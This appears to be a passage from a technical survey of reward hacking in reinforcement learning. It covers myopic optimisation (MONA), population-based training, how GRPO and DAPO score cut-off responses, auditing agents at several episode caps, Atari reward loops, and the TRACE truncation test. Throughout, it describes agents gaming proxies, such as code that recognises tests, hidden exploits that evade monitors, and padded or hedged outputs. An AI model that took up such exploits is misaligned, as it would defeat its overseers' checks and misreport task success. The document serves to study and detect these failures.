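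Developers can't easily judge when MONA is worth the loss in capability. They have little evidence that they need it unless they can see the hacking, and then they can fix the reward instead and keep the more capable method. In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues thought MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of the time and recommended better monitoring first. But they warned that an agent trained against a monitor may learn to evade it, and suggested MONA for cases where even a low rate of hidden failures would be unacceptable.

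MONA does not prevent hacking within a single step. In the second step of the coding task, the agent could still write a program that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. Farquhar and colleagues consider such hacks easier to detect than multi-step ones, as long as each step is small enough for an overseer to judge accurately. If a designer treated a whole week of work as one step, MONA would not protect against any hacking during that week.

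The protection also disappears if the approval depends on outcomes. In the loan task, the researchers had a fixed copy of the model read the agent's summary and make the decision, then used the result as the approval for the summary. The agent soon learned again to convey nationality through tone, because doing so helped the copy choose the rewarded answer. At the extreme, an overseer could run the episode to the end and approve each action according to the final return, which would recreate ordinary reinforcement learning. A more powerful predictor, such as a prediction market, can cause a similar problem, because traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high reward without telling anyone why.

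A model may also plan ahead for reasons other than the reward in this stage of training. For example, language models write coherent paragraphs even though they learn to predict one token at a time. Farquhar and colleagues cite Richard Ngo's 2020 criticism of myopic training, that a model can learn to optimise within an episode. Such a model might carry out a long exploit that its reinforcement learning never encouraged. MONA removes one source of the incentive to plan ahead, but it can't guarantee that the model won't do so.

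Another weakness of horizons longer than one step is that rewards beyond the horizon can still influence the agent, because the stretches of reward that training considers at each step overlap. At step 1, an agent with a horizon of ten steps doesn't count a reward on step 15. But that reward affects what the agent will do from step 6 onwards, which can change what it expects to earn by step 10. The agent may also complete part of an exploit's set-up by chance and then find the payoff within its horizon. Shortening the horizon also doesn't always lower the return. In one small problem, an agent that looks one step ahead happens to choose a path worth 91 points, while one that looks two steps ahead chooses a path worth −91.

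### Long-term incentives from an outer loop

A long-term incentive can also return through another part of the training process. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies algorithms that can improve their scores by changing their own future inputs. For example, a news recommender might become more accurate by driving away users whose clicks are hard to predict. An algorithm that optimizes only its immediate score has no incentive to do this.

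They tested this with a game in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Its reward depends on what it did last time and what it does now:

| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the agent's reward by half a point now and raises it by one point on the next step, so it increases the discounted return when γ is above 0.5. At γ = 0, the agent should always defect. Cooperation here represents the unwanted behaviour of giving up reward now to get more later.

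Agents trained at γ = 0 with REINFORCE, a standard policy-gradient method, almost always defected. Krueger and colleagues then added *population-based training*, which trains many agents at once and periodically replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. Many agents then cooperated, even though each still learned at γ = 0. An agent that keeps cooperating gets a reward of 0 per step and one that keeps defecting gets −0.5, so selection favoured cooperators. The effect was stronger with larger populations and more frequent replacement.

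Some agents cooperated even without this outer loop. In three of five runs, a Q-learning agent with γ = 0 cooperated about 80% to 90% of the time. It tended to repeat its last action, so it mostly experienced cooperating after it had cooperated, which earned 0, and defecting after it had defected, which earned −0.5. It therefore failed to learn that defecting always earns more on the current step.

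The proposed remedy, *context swapping*, rotates the agents through separate copies of the environment, so the benefit of an agent's preparation goes to whichever agent arrives next. In the game, this in most cases reduced cooperation to nearly the level seen without an outer loop. It didn't work well in a simulated news recommender, where population-based training raised accuracy faster but also changed users' interests more.

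The same reasoning applies to choices developers make by hand. Suppose a team trains 20 agents with MONA and keeps the one with the highest proxy return over whole episodes. If one agent has picked up a multi-step exploit by chance, the team is likely to select that agent. Choosing by single-step scores, or by a separate measure of the intended objective, would avoid selecting for the exploit.

### Short horizons as protection against a poor model

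An older argument for short horizons concerns a different problem. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, studied agents that estimate how their environment works from limited data and then plan using that estimate. They found that these agents can get better results by planning with a lower γ than the one used for evaluation, even when computing time is no concern.

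They attribute this to the larger number of policies that can look optimal at a higher γ. They fixed the rewards and counted the policies that would be optimal under at least one set of rules for how actions change the state. At γ = 0, the only such policy, apart from ties, takes the highest immediate reward in every state. The number never falls as γ rises, and with ten states and two actions it eventually reaches at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies. With so many candidates and little data, the planner is likely to choose a policy that looks optimal because of errors in its model, much as a curve with too many parameters fits the noise in the data.

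Jiang and colleagues prove an upper bound on the total loss that has two parts. The first is the loss from ignoring later rewards, which is at most the difference between the two effective horizons multiplied by the largest reward. If evaluation uses γ = 0.99 and planning uses γ = 0.9, that is 100 − 10 = 90 times the largest reward. The second is the loss from errors in the model, which grows as the planning γ rises and shrinks as the agent collects more data. In experiments on 1,000 random problems, the best planning γ was often below the evaluation γ of 0.99, and it tended to rise with more data.

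More data therefore weakens this case for a short horizon, but it doesn't correct a wrong reward. An agent with a perfect model of Camera Dropbox would know exactly how to block the camera. A designer who lowered γ because data was scarce might raise it again as the data improved, and so remove an unintended protection against exploits.

### Choosing between a low γ, a short cap and approval

Lowering γ is the easiest change, because it alters only one number and needs no overseer. It makes sense when honest work earns reward quickly and the likely exploits take a long time to set up. It can backfire when the exploit starts earning first, as in the worked example, where the honest route has the higher discounted return only in a middle range of γ. Discounting also never removes a distant reward completely. At γ = 0.9, an exploit worth 10,000 points still counts for about 52 from 50 steps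 away, whereas a fixed horizon of ten steps would exclude it entirely.

A short episode cap limits how much reward an agent can collect by repeating a loop and how much damage it can do in one run. The cap prevents a multi-step exploit only if it is shorter than the exploit, and the coding and loan agents hacked their rewards in episodes of two steps. If training bootstraps at the cap, the estimated return still includes the value of later rewards. A cap short enough to exclude an exploit may also leave too little time for the real task.

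An approval reward lets developers train an agent on long tasks without reinforcing its actions for their distant results. This is the strongest reason to use one when exploits may be too subtle to detect. However, the overseer has to judge individual steps well without relying on how they turned out, and the agent may miss good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. If the approval is too noisy for the agent to learn the task at a horizon of one step, the results from Camera Dropbox suggest lengthening the horizon gradually and measuring performance on the intended objective at each length, because blocking the camera would look like progress if judged by proxy reward alone.

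## Handling cut-off responses in language-model training

Reinforcement learning on language models usually involves neither discounting nor a short optimisation horizon. The model writes until it finishes or reaches a length cap, a grader scores the response once, and training uses that score to reinforce or discourage everything the model wrote. The trainer still has to decide how to score a response that the cap cut off.

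### Episodes with one reward

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) treats each token as an action and the question plus the text so far as the state. The episode ends when the model writes an end-of-response marker or runs out of tokens. For an agent that uses tools, an episode is a series of turns. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a common scheme in which the agent receives only one reward, at the end of the interaction. Under this scheme, no loop can give the agent a point at each step, as the loop in the worked example does.

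The cap can be on tokens, turns or time. Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025), an account of training a coding agent, describes a maximum context length, a maximum number of steps and a 20-minute limit on generation. Training caps are often tighter than the limits an agent will have later. Tang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model*, allowed their coding agent about 65,000 tokens and 60 turns in training, but twice as many tokens and 150 turns in tests. They used the shorter limits to save computation, so an agent stopped at turn 60 has been interrupted before its task was over.

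For a robot, the usual remedy is to bootstrap from the estimated value of the interrupted state. *Group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), a common method for language models, has no such estimate. It samples a group of responses to the same question and gives response *i*, with reward *r*ᵢ, the *advantage*

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Training makes the tokens of a response more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. The group's mean reward is the baseline for every response to a question, and nothing in the method predicts how an unfinished response would have turned out. Liu and colleagues explain that people prefer such methods because training a separate value model takes a lot of compute. Without a value model, the trainer has to choose a rule for cut-off responses.

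### Eight responses under four rules

Suppose a model responds to a question eight times. Three responses are correct, three are wrong, and two reach the length cap without giving an answer. A correct response scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0. The table gives the advantage of each response under four rules for handling the two that were cut off.

| Rule for cut-off responses | Correct | Wrong | Cut off |
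|---|---|---|---|
| Score 0, like a wrong answer | +1.29 | −0.77 | −0.77 |
| Remove from the group | +1.00 | −1.00 | no update |
| Score 0 and count in the mean, but don't train on them | +1.29 | −0.77 | no update |
| Score −1, worse than a wrong answer | +1.12 | −0.16 | −1.44 |

In the first row, the mean reward is 3/8 and the standard deviation is 0.484, so a correct answer gets (1 − 0.375)/0.484 = 1.29. In the second row, six responses remain, and the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5.

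The second and third rules are both forms of *masking*, or leaving a response out of the update, but they differ in whether they encourage the model to finish. When the trainer removes cut-off responses from the group, the advantages of the six finished ones add up to zero, so training favours correct answers over wrong ones but doesn't favour finishing. When the cut-off responses still count in the mean, the advantages of the finished ones add up to +1.55, which makes finishing more likely overall. *SynPlanResearch-R1* (2026), a method for training research agents, uses this version for runs that fail only because they reach a token or turn limit.

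### Scoring a cut-off as a failure

Scoring cut-off responses as failures is simple, and it is accurate if the user would have the same limit and get no answer. It also rewards guessing early. Suppose the model is near the token limit and has a 20% chance of being right if it guesses now. If it continues, it has a 10% chance of finishing with a correct answer and will otherwise run out of tokens. Guessing has the higher expected score, 0.2 against 0.1, although the model can only solve the problem by continuing.

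A harsher score for cut-offs strengthens this incentive, for the same reason that Lamb and colleagues' harsher budget rule favoured giving up. If a cut-off scores −1 and a wrong answer 0, continuing beats the 20% guess only when its chance of success is above 60%. *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (2025) gives −1 to responses over the limit, treating them as worse than wrong answers, because about 10% of the model's responses in preliminary experiments were abnormally long from excessive repetition. In the table, this rule reduces the penalty for a wrong answer from 0.77 to 0.16, because the two cut-offs lower the mean.

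Some developers score overlong responses as failures to make models write less. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) gives a reward of 1 only to answers that are both correct and below a chosen length. In other cases, the pressure to write less is a side effect of capping length because computing power is limited. *PAEC* (2026) used a cap of 3,072 tokens, which at first cut off about a tenth of responses. That share fell as the model adapted.

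### Why long failures can be cheap

A penalty for cut-off responses may also be weaker than it looks. The original version of GRPO averages the training loss over the tokens in each response, so an advantage of −0.77 has one-twentieth as much effect on each token of a 20,480-token response as on each token of a 1,024-token one. When the cap is on tokens, cut-off responses are the longest in the group, so they get the weakest penalty per token.

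Liu and colleagues call this a length bias, which favours short responses among correct answers and long responses among wrong ones. They removed the divisions by response length and by the group's standard deviation, and called the result Dr. GRPO, for "GRPO Done Right". (Without the division by standard deviation, the advantages in the table's first row would be +0.625 and −0.375.) They tested it by training a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters on school mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise.

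With ordinary GRPO, responses kept getting longer after the reward had begun to level off. Dr. GRPO prevented this, and its wrong answers on five mathematics benchmarks were much shorter. These results suggest that the loss calculation caused some of the growth in length, which had often been read as a sign that the model was learning to reason. Liu and colleagues found the same division by length in five open-source implementations of PPO, although PPO's formula doesn't include it.

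*RL in Name Only?* (2025) reports a similar effect. Models trained on both correct and incorrect responses wrote longer outputs than models trained only on correct ones.

The choice of replacement also matters. *DAPO* (2025), an open training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, gives every token in the group equal weight, so long stretches of gibberish and repetition receive their full penalty. It reports more stable training and healthier growth in length. *Ring-Zero* (2026), however, attributes what it calls "length inertia" to this kind of loss. Long correct responses contain more tokens to reinforce, and the model learned to write more even on easy questions.

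### Masking cut-off responses

*DAPO* argues against scoring cut-off responses as failures because this can punish sound reasoning for being long. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-32B on mathematics problems, sampling 16 responses to each, and measured accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. Masking cut-off responses raised accuracy from 30% with ordinary GRPO to 36% and made training more stable.

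Masking removes the penalty for rambling until the tokens run out. In the guessing example, the table's second row gives an advantage of +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. Guessing now gives 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average. Continuing gives +0.1, because the 90% of attempts that run out of tokens have no effect on training. The model therefore does better by continuing, even when it has almost no chance of finishing.

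*EasyPPO* (Zhou, Mang and colleagues, 2026) uses PPO, which has a critic to estimate values. It proves in a simplified setting that masking cut-off responses for both the model and an accurate critic optimises the expected reward *among finished responses*. Suppose one policy finishes 80% of its responses and gets half of those right, for an overall score of 40%. Another finishes 20% and gets 70% of those right, for an overall score of 14%. The second policy scores higher under this objective.

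They tested three treatments on Qwen3.5-9B, with 200 programming problems and a cap of 32,768 tokens:

- Without masking, the reward repeatedly collapsed.
- With masking for both the model and the critic, the reward among finished responses improved, but the share of responses cut off approached 100% and the overall reward stayed low.
- With masking for the model only, the overall reward was highest and training was the most stable, although cut-offs still spiked and the reward dropped near step 160.

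The critic in the last treatment was still trained on the low scores of cut-off responses, so finished responses looked better by comparison. The group mean plays a similar role in GRPO, so including cut-off responses in it should help for the same reason. This is an inference from the arithmetic, because Zhou and colleagues ran the comparison with PPO.

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Training Bottlenecks*, varied the amount of masking in a GRPO-style method for coding. With more masking, responses grew faster towards the length cap, and accuracy rose quickly and then fell. Accuracy rose more slowly with less masking but peaked higher. Their preferred rule masks only a random share of the responses that reach the cap, and never those whose last 128 tokens repeat the previous 128, so endless repetition still counts against the model.

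*Part I* (2025), a comparison of training techniques for reasoning models, found that masking cut-off responses made responses longer when the threshold was 20,000 tokens but shorter when it was 8,000. At the higher threshold, most of the masked responses were unproductive anyway.

Masking can also leave too little to learn from. If three of eight responses are correct and the other five are cut off, removing the five leaves three identical scores, so every advantage is zero. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a training run that stalled this way. Many good responses reached the length cap, so masking removed most of the batch and the reward stopped rising. Raising the cap fixed the problem.

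### Charging for length

A graded penalty warns the model before it reaches the cap. The "soft overlong punishment" in *DAPO* adds the following to the reward of a response with *L* tokens:

$$\text{penalty}(L) = \begin{cases} 0 & L \le 16{,}384 \\ -\dfrac{L-16{,}384}{4{,}096} & 16{,}384 < L \le 20{,}480 \end{cases}$$

Responses are capped at 20,480 tokens. A correct answer scores 1 and anything else scores −1, but a length penalty lowers the score of a correct 18,432-token answer to 0.5, which still beats a short wrong one. Adding this penalty raised the AIME score from 38% to 41%. The researchers added their techniques one after another, so the three-point gain measures the penalty's effect on top of the earlier changes, including one to how far each update can go.

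Such a penalty can reward a model for skipping checks. In the last 4,096 tokens, a check that takes 1,024 tokens lowers the reward by 0.25. Turning a wrong answer into a correct one raises the reward by 2, so the check increases the expected reward only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 12.5 percentage points.

If a length penalty is badly balanced, a model may score best by giving short, wrong answers, which *HMPO* (2026) describes as reward hacking. HMPO gives a brevity bonus only to correct answers, but it gives zero to correct answers over its length budget. One of the training runs in *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) instead penalises only responses that score no better than their group's average, deducting up to 0.25 as they grow past 32,768 tokens. This encourages the model to give up early on problems it is likely to fail, without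 encouraging it to cut promising solutions short.

Another option is to give several problems one shared token budget. In *Batched Contextual Reinforcement II* (2026), the model solves problems in order within a fixed number of tokens, and unfinished ones score zero. Extra reasoning lowers the reward only if it leaves too few tokens for a later answer. As a side effect, the model will probably guess quickly at a hard early problem to save tokens for easier ones.

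A trainer needs to know why runs are long before penalising length. *T1* (2026) describes a run in which 98.3% of an agent's attempts to summarise its full history failed. The agent lost track of what it had done and repeated work, so the average run grew from 22 turns to 30 and more runs hit their time limits. A length penalty would not have fixed the memory problem.

### Grading unfinished work

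When a coding agent runs out of time, the grader can still test the files it left behind. This avoids wasting a good solution, but it rewards work the agent never submitted. Together AI gives the example of an agent that fixes a bug in its first ten steps, perhaps without realising it, and then edits random files until it reaches the limit. If the tests still pass, training reinforces the pointless edits along with the fix.

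DeepSWE masks every run that reaches its context, step or time limit, so the agent earns reward only for work it deliberately submits. In a comparison on Qwen3-14B, this prevented or delayed a collapse in reward. The agent also came to write less at each step and take more steps. The final 32-billion-parameter agent solved 42.2% of a standard set of software problems on its first attempt, but that figure reflects the whole training recipe, not just the masking. Scoring unsubmitted work as a failure would also have withheld reward for it, but would have penalized the agent for running out of time.

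Tang and colleagues also require the agent to submit its patch as a separate action, and training excludes runs that reach a limit before submission. Their ordinary GRPO agent averaged 52 of its 60 permitted turns. It ran fewer tests as training went on, from 2.87 per run early in the first pass through the tasks to 1.58 early in the second. An agent short of turns might well skip tests, but Tang and colleagues don't establish the cause of the decline and didn't vary the turn limit.

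Grading unfinished written answers can reward a model for stating a guess early and then continuing to write. *GlyphBench* (2026) evaluates models with such a rule, counting a cut-off response as correct if the grader can extract a correct answer from it. In training, the same rule would let a model secure its score with an early answer and then ramble without penalty.

### Resuming the run or raising the cap

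A trainer can also pause an unfinished run and continue it later. For an agent, this requires saving both the conversation and a matching copy of the environment, because the agent's actions change files and running programs (*Belayer*, 2026).

When the conversation is too long for the model's context, the trainer can split it into segments. *ECHO* (2026) gives every segment the advantage of the whole run, so early work still gets credit for a late success. In *QUEST* (2026), research agents trained on runs of at most 100 turns could continue for more than 200. If there is no penalty for extra segments, however, the agent has no reason to stop when it isn't making progress. *ECHO* also notes that summarising the history to make room leads to more turns and longer responses. *LexiHorizon* (2026) instead abandons an overlong search and restarts the agent from the original question, up to a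 set number of times.

A hardware fault may also interrupt a run, and scoring that run as a failure would penalise the model for something it didn't cause. In *GLM-5* (2026), the training system detects failed servers and routes retries to healthy ones.

Many recipes raise the cap on response length in stages, which uses less compute than training with the longest cap throughout. This changes what training rewards even if the grader stays the same. If cut-off responses are scored as failures, a correct response that takes 12,000 tokens fails under an 8,192-token cap but succeeds under a 16,384-token cap. A shortcut that fits in 2,000 tokens succeeds under both, so the early stage reinforces it before longer legitimate solutions can earn reward.

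*Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) trains on software engineering in a separate stage, because those runs are slower and usually need more context. Longer caps can also waste tokens. When *Ring-Zero* gave its model 32,000 more tokens, responses grew to fill the extra space even on problems that weren't difficult.

By 2026, there was still no standard way to handle cut-off responses, even within one project. Of the five training runs in *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super*, two had no special reward terms for length or cut-offs, one penalised overlong failures, and two used what the paper lists as a "cut-off floor". *Long-MDR* (2026), a recipe for research agents, penalises reaching the cap only when the agent fails the task, but penalises repeated searches even when the answer is correct.

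### Effects on reward hacking

Most of these experiments measured accuracy, length or stability. Higher accuracy doesn't establish that a model hacks its reward less, and reward can collapse for reasons other than hacking. The closest direct evidence comes from *CoRe* (Wen, Sun and colleagues, 2026), which trained a model to rewrite search queries for a short-video platform. The model sees a query and the last video the user watched, and writes a more specific query of up to 30 tokens. Its reward depends on how relevant the platform's search system then rates videos that users clicked, compared with those they ignored.

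The model learned to hedge by adding phrases that covered several possible meanings. The search system slightly favoured queries that shared more words with a video, so hedging raised the reward. Many rewrites reached the cap, but the grader scored only the first 30 tokens and had no information that the model would have continued. The reward kept improving while rewrites grew longer and more of them were cut off.

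Wen and colleagues added a small penalty for length and another for being cut off. By their formula, a rewrite stopped at 30 tokens loses about 3% of its reward. They then trained two versions on the same week of data:

| | Without penalties | With penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 27.56 tokens | 22.89 tokens |
| Share cut off | 82% | 38% |
| Relevance score for clicked videos | 0.374 | 0.394 |

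The penalties reduced the symptoms of the exploit without lowering the relevance score. But Wen and colleagues didn't count hedging rewrites. They also added both penalties at once, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of penalising cut-offs. They trained on pairs of better and worse rewrites instead of using GRPO.

Two other reports describe exploits that involve length. In *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025), a model trained without a length penalty wrote ever longer answers while its reasoning stayed about the same length, which the paper calls reward hacking. With the penalty, answers were shorter, and answer and reasoning length grew together. *Ring-Zero* describes a model that exploited a loose format rule, and its responses lengthened rapidly while the reward stayed flat. The researchers adopted a stricter format that gives credit only to responses that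 end properly. Both cases concern padding or formatting, so they provide little evidence about exploits such as writing code that recognises its tests.

For that kind of exploit, arithmetic suggests that the treatment of cut-off responses could matter a great deal. Suppose a coding agent makes eight attempts at a task. Four use a quick trick that passes the tests. The other four attempt an honest repair, and two of these finish and pass while two run out of time. The table gives the average advantage of each approach.

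| Rule for cut-off attempts | Quick trick | Honest repair |
|---|---|---|
| Score 0 | +0.58 | −0.58 |
| Remove from the group | 0 | 0 |
| Count in the mean, but don't train on them | +0.58 | +0.29 |

Scoring cut-off attempts as failures makes the trick look much better than honest work, although both pass whenever they finish. Removing those attempts eliminates this advantage but doesn't penalise the trick, and training would favour the trick again if one of the finished repairs had failed its tests. If an exploit took longer than honest work, failure scoring would penalise the exploit more often.

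Nobody appears to have trained the same model on the same hackable tasks, changing only the treatment of cut-off runs, and counted the exploits. Such a test would need to measure how often the agent finishes as well as how often it cheats.

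## Testing for exploits by changing the length of the run

An auditor without the budget to retrain an agent can run the same policy for longer or shorter than in training, which costs much less. If the auditor records both the proxy reward and the intended objective at several lengths, the results show whether an exploit grows with time, and how fast.

### Running a frozen policy at several caps

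The auditor first freezes the policy by switching off learning, so that the agent can't change during the test. The auditor then chooses caps on episode length both below and above the training cap, with at least one far above it. For an agent trained with a cap of 200 steps, these might be 100, 200, 400 and 2,000.

If the agent can't observe the time, the auditor can do a single run of 2,000 steps and read off the running totals at 100, 200 and 400, because a long run contains all the shorter ones. An agent that can observe the time needs two sets of runs. In the first, its clock starts at each test cap and counts down to zero. In the second, the clock starts at 200, as in training, counts down to zero and stays there while the simulation continues.

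The table gives invented results for five agents, all trained with a cap of 200 steps. The first number in each cell is the undiscounted proxy reward and the second is the intended objective.

| Behaviour | 100 steps | 200 steps | 400 steps | 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finishes a task once | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| Steady honest work | 100 / 100 | 200 / 200 | 400 / 400 | 2,000 / 2,000 |
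| Paying loop | 80 / 0 | 180 / 0 | 380 / 0 | 1,980 / 0 |
| Last-moment dive, clock starting at 200 | 100 / 100 | 205 / 205 | 205 / 205 | 205 / 205 |
| Delayed failure | 100 / 100 | 200 / 200 | 400 / 400 | 600 / 600 |

The loop's proxy reward rises by one point a step while the intended objective stays at zero. The intended objective would fall if each lap did some damage. A straight line through the loop's proxy rewards reaches zero at 20 steps, which is the set-up time. From the set-up time and the reward per step, the auditor can work out the break-even cap of 120 steps without knowing how the exploit works.

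When proxy reward is plotted against run length, steady work on the intended task produces the same slope as an exploit loop, so the plot alone can't distinguish them. If no one has defined a measure of the intended objective, someone can watch a few of the longest runs to see what the agent is doing.

The diving agent's totals stop rising at exactly 200 steps, because it then dives forward for five extra points and falls. When the clock counts down to each test cap instead, the dive moves with it and the totals are 105, 205, 405 and 2,005. Comparing the two sets of runs shows that the clock triggers the dive. An agent that loops and then finishes on the last step shifts in a similar way, finishing on step 100, 200 or 400 depending on the cap, whereas an honest agent finishes on step 50 every time. Either exploiting agent might behave differently when the clock reads 2,000, though, because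 it has never seen a number above 200.

The last agent works properly until step 600 and then breaks down. An auditor who stopped at 400 steps would have judged it reliable. The breakdown may not be reward hacking, since a long run can put an agent in states it never met in training. Not every agent breaks down in a long run, and Pardo and colleagues' Hopper agent hopped for a million steps.

### Retraining at a second cap

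Testing a frozen policy can reveal only the exploits it has already learned. In the worked example, an agent trained well with a cap of 100 steps finishes the task and earns 100 points. It will do the same when tested at any longer cap, so its score stays flat and the auditor sees no sign of the exploit. The loop appears only after retraining with a longer cap.

| Training cap | Tested at 100 steps | Tested at 200 steps |
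|---|---|---|
| 100 steps | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| 200 steps | 80 / 0 | 180 / 0 |

Comparing the columns shows the effect of running the same policy for longer, while comparing the rows shows how the training cap affected what the agent learned.

The second cap should be above the break-even cap of any exploit the auditor suspects. The discount factor, the treatment of timeouts and the total number of training steps should stay the same, because changing them could also explain a difference between the runs. With a fixed number of steps, doubling the cap may halve the number of episodes, so the agent gets less practice at the start of the task. A single run without an exploit is weak evidence that none exists, since only one of the three Q\*bert runs by Chrabaszcz and colleagues appeared to learn the million-point bug, although all three used the same settings.

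Retraining a large language model may cost too much, and a possible alternative is to estimate which exploits are likely to emerge. For its *reward hacking indicators*, EleutherAI started a model's reasoning with short passages that tend to lead to an exploit, then used the results to estimate how often the model would use the exploit without them. Early in training, the estimates were too low by orders of magnitude, but their trend perfectly separated the types of exploit that later emerged from those that didn't. EleutherAI cautions that the method still needs testing in actual reinforcement learning runs.

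### Atari scores with and without a time limit

Toromanoff and colleagues made a comparison of this kind in 2019 on 61 Atari games. They trained Rainbow, which combines six improvements to DQN, and Rainbow-IQN, their own extension of it, for 200 million frames per game. Episodes had no practical time limit, and the team recorded scores after 5 minutes of play, after 30 minutes and at the end.

Published studies of Atari agents used different time limits per episode, most often 30 minutes but sometimes 5. In games where the agent never dies, such as Atlantis and Enduro, the longer limit gives a score about six times as high. A limit also makes strong agents look alike. Three leading agents had almost the same published scores on Atlantis and Video Pinball because all of them were still playing when time ran out. Some papers also made mistakes about the limit. The best published score on Atlantis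 was 2,311,815, which Toromanoff and colleagues considered impossible in 30 minutes. Their own Rainbow agent scored 858,765 in that time.

The average result is on a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is the human world record. It covers 58 games, because three others have no registered record.

| Time allowed | Rainbow, median | Rainbow, mean | Rainbow-IQN, median | Rainbow-IQN, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
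| 5 minutes | 2.35% | 14.86% | 2.61% | 17.62% |
| 30 minutes | 2.61% | 17.09% | 2.81% | 20.18% |
| No limit | 2.83% | 24.54% | 3.13% | 30.89% |

Atlantis and Defender account for most of the last jump in Rainbow's mean. The agent was still scoring in both games after 100 hours, so the researchers counted each score as 200% of the world record. At 30 minutes, the scores had been about 8% and 0.4%. Replacing them raises the mean by 6.75 percentage points, out of a total rise of 7.45, so the size of the jump depends largely on the choice of 200%. The median barely changes because the time limit makes little difference in most games.

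### Five reward loops

Besides the repeated bonus in Bank Heist, Toromanoff and colleagues found very similar reward loops in Elevator Action, Kangaroo, Krull and Tutankham. The table gives Rainbow's scores in these games, followed by its scores in two games where it simply survived for a long time.

| Game | 5 minutes | 30 minutes | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank Heist | 1,563 | 1,563 | 1,563 |
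| Elevator Action | 13,421 | 85,499 | 85,499 |
| Kangaroo | 13,242 | 13,242 | 13,242 |
| Krull | 4,697 | 4,697 | 4,697 |
| Tutankham | 177 | 177 | 177 |
| Atlantis | 129,392 | 858,765 | still rising after 100 hours |
| Enduro | 370 | 2,333 | 6,044 |

Only Elevator Action has the rising score expected from a loop that keeps earning points, and even that score stops growing at some point after five minutes. Its sixfold rise is also about the same as the rise from ordinary play in Atlantis and Enduro. Elevator Action is one of the three games without a world record, so the only loop whose score grew with time had no effect on the averages.

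The other four scores don't change after five minutes. In Bank Heist, the agent kept collecting its bonus until the game timed out, but Toromanoff and colleagues don't explain why the scores stopped rising in the other three. A test whose shortest cap was five minutes would have missed all four loops, so caps well below the usual length are worth including.

Rainbow's low scores in these four games are a better clue. It got only about 1% to 3% of the way from random play to the world record. Because training clipped the rewards, the proxy reward was closer to a count of how often the agent scored than to its point total. An auditor who plotted the clipped reward next to the game score might have noticed that the agent scored often but gained few points.

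### A limit on time without reward

Toromanoff and colleagues concluded that episodes should have no cap in training or testing. In practice they allowed 100 hours, and ended an episode early if the agent went five minutes without reward. They needed the five-minute rule because of bugs in the software that runs the games. Battle Zone regularly got stuck in a state where even 20 hours of random actions neither scored nor ended the game, and Yars' Revenge sometimes did the same.

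The rule handles these bugs and also ends episodes in which the agent does nothing, such as when it never serves in Tennis. But a loop that keeps earning rewards never triggers the rule, because each reward restarts the five minutes. An agent that collected one point every four minutes could earn 1,500 points over the full 100 hours.

A rule that ends the run after a set number of steps without reward can even favour an exploit over the honest route. In the worked example, a limit of 30 steps would stop the honest route before its only reward, on step 50. It would not stop the loop, which earns reward from step 21 onwards. A limit on time without progress towards the intended objective would stop the loop, but someone would have to measure that progress during the run.

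A score counter can also hide the size of an exploit. In Asterix, Video Pinball and Defender, the software sent a reward of −1,000,000 when the score reached a million, which returned the score to zero. An agent that earned 3.2 million points would finish with 200,000. In early tests on Asterix, the agent's scores climbed to a million and then scattered between zero and a million although it was playing almost perfectly, so a weaker agent could have had a higher reported score.

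Toromanoff and colleagues recommend detecting and ignoring very large negative rewards, because no genuine reward in the 61 games was below −1,000. The reset would barely affect the reward used to train the agent, since clipping reduces a loss of a million points to a loss of one.

### Cutting a language model's reasoning short

For a language model that answers one question and stops, a shorter run can be more informative than a longer one, which may reveal little. Many models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. If a model can already give the rewarded answer when this reasoning is cut off after a small part, it may have got the answer from somewhere other than the reasoning.

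Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, turned this idea into a test called TRACE, for "Truncated Reasoning AUC Evaluation". They wanted to detect *implicit* reward hacking, in which the written reasoning looks sound and never mentions the exploit. Their premise is that a model usually adopts an exploit because it is easier than doing the task. The test works as follows:

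1. Take a complete response and cut the reasoning off at several percentages of its length.
2. At each cut, add the markers that end the reasoning and begin the answer, so the model has to answer immediately.
3. Score the forced answers with the proxy reward. For maths, this is the share of five sampled answers that earn the reward. For code, it is the share of test cases that one answer passes, or 1 if the answer uses a loophole in the grader.
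4. Plot this score against the percentage of the reasoning kept, and measure the area under the curve.
5. Flag the response as hacking if the area is larger than the average for the same model before reinforcement learning.

The table shows the calculation for two invented responses. The area between two neighbouring cuts is the distance between them multiplied by the average of their scores.

| Reasoning kept | 10% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
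|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest response | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.325 |
| Hacking response | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |

The largest possible area here is 0.9, because the first cut is at 10%.

### How TRACE performed

Wang, Joshi and colleagues trained models to hack by adding loopholes to maths and programming problems. In one maths setting, the correct answer appeared before the question, disguised as a problem number. In another, the grader accepted any negative number as well as the correct answer. In the first code setting, the prompt contained a correct solution and an instruction not to use it, or to admit to cheating if the model did. In the second, the grader gave full reward to any program containing the word "else". The responses were short, capped at 1,024 tokens for maths and 600 for code.

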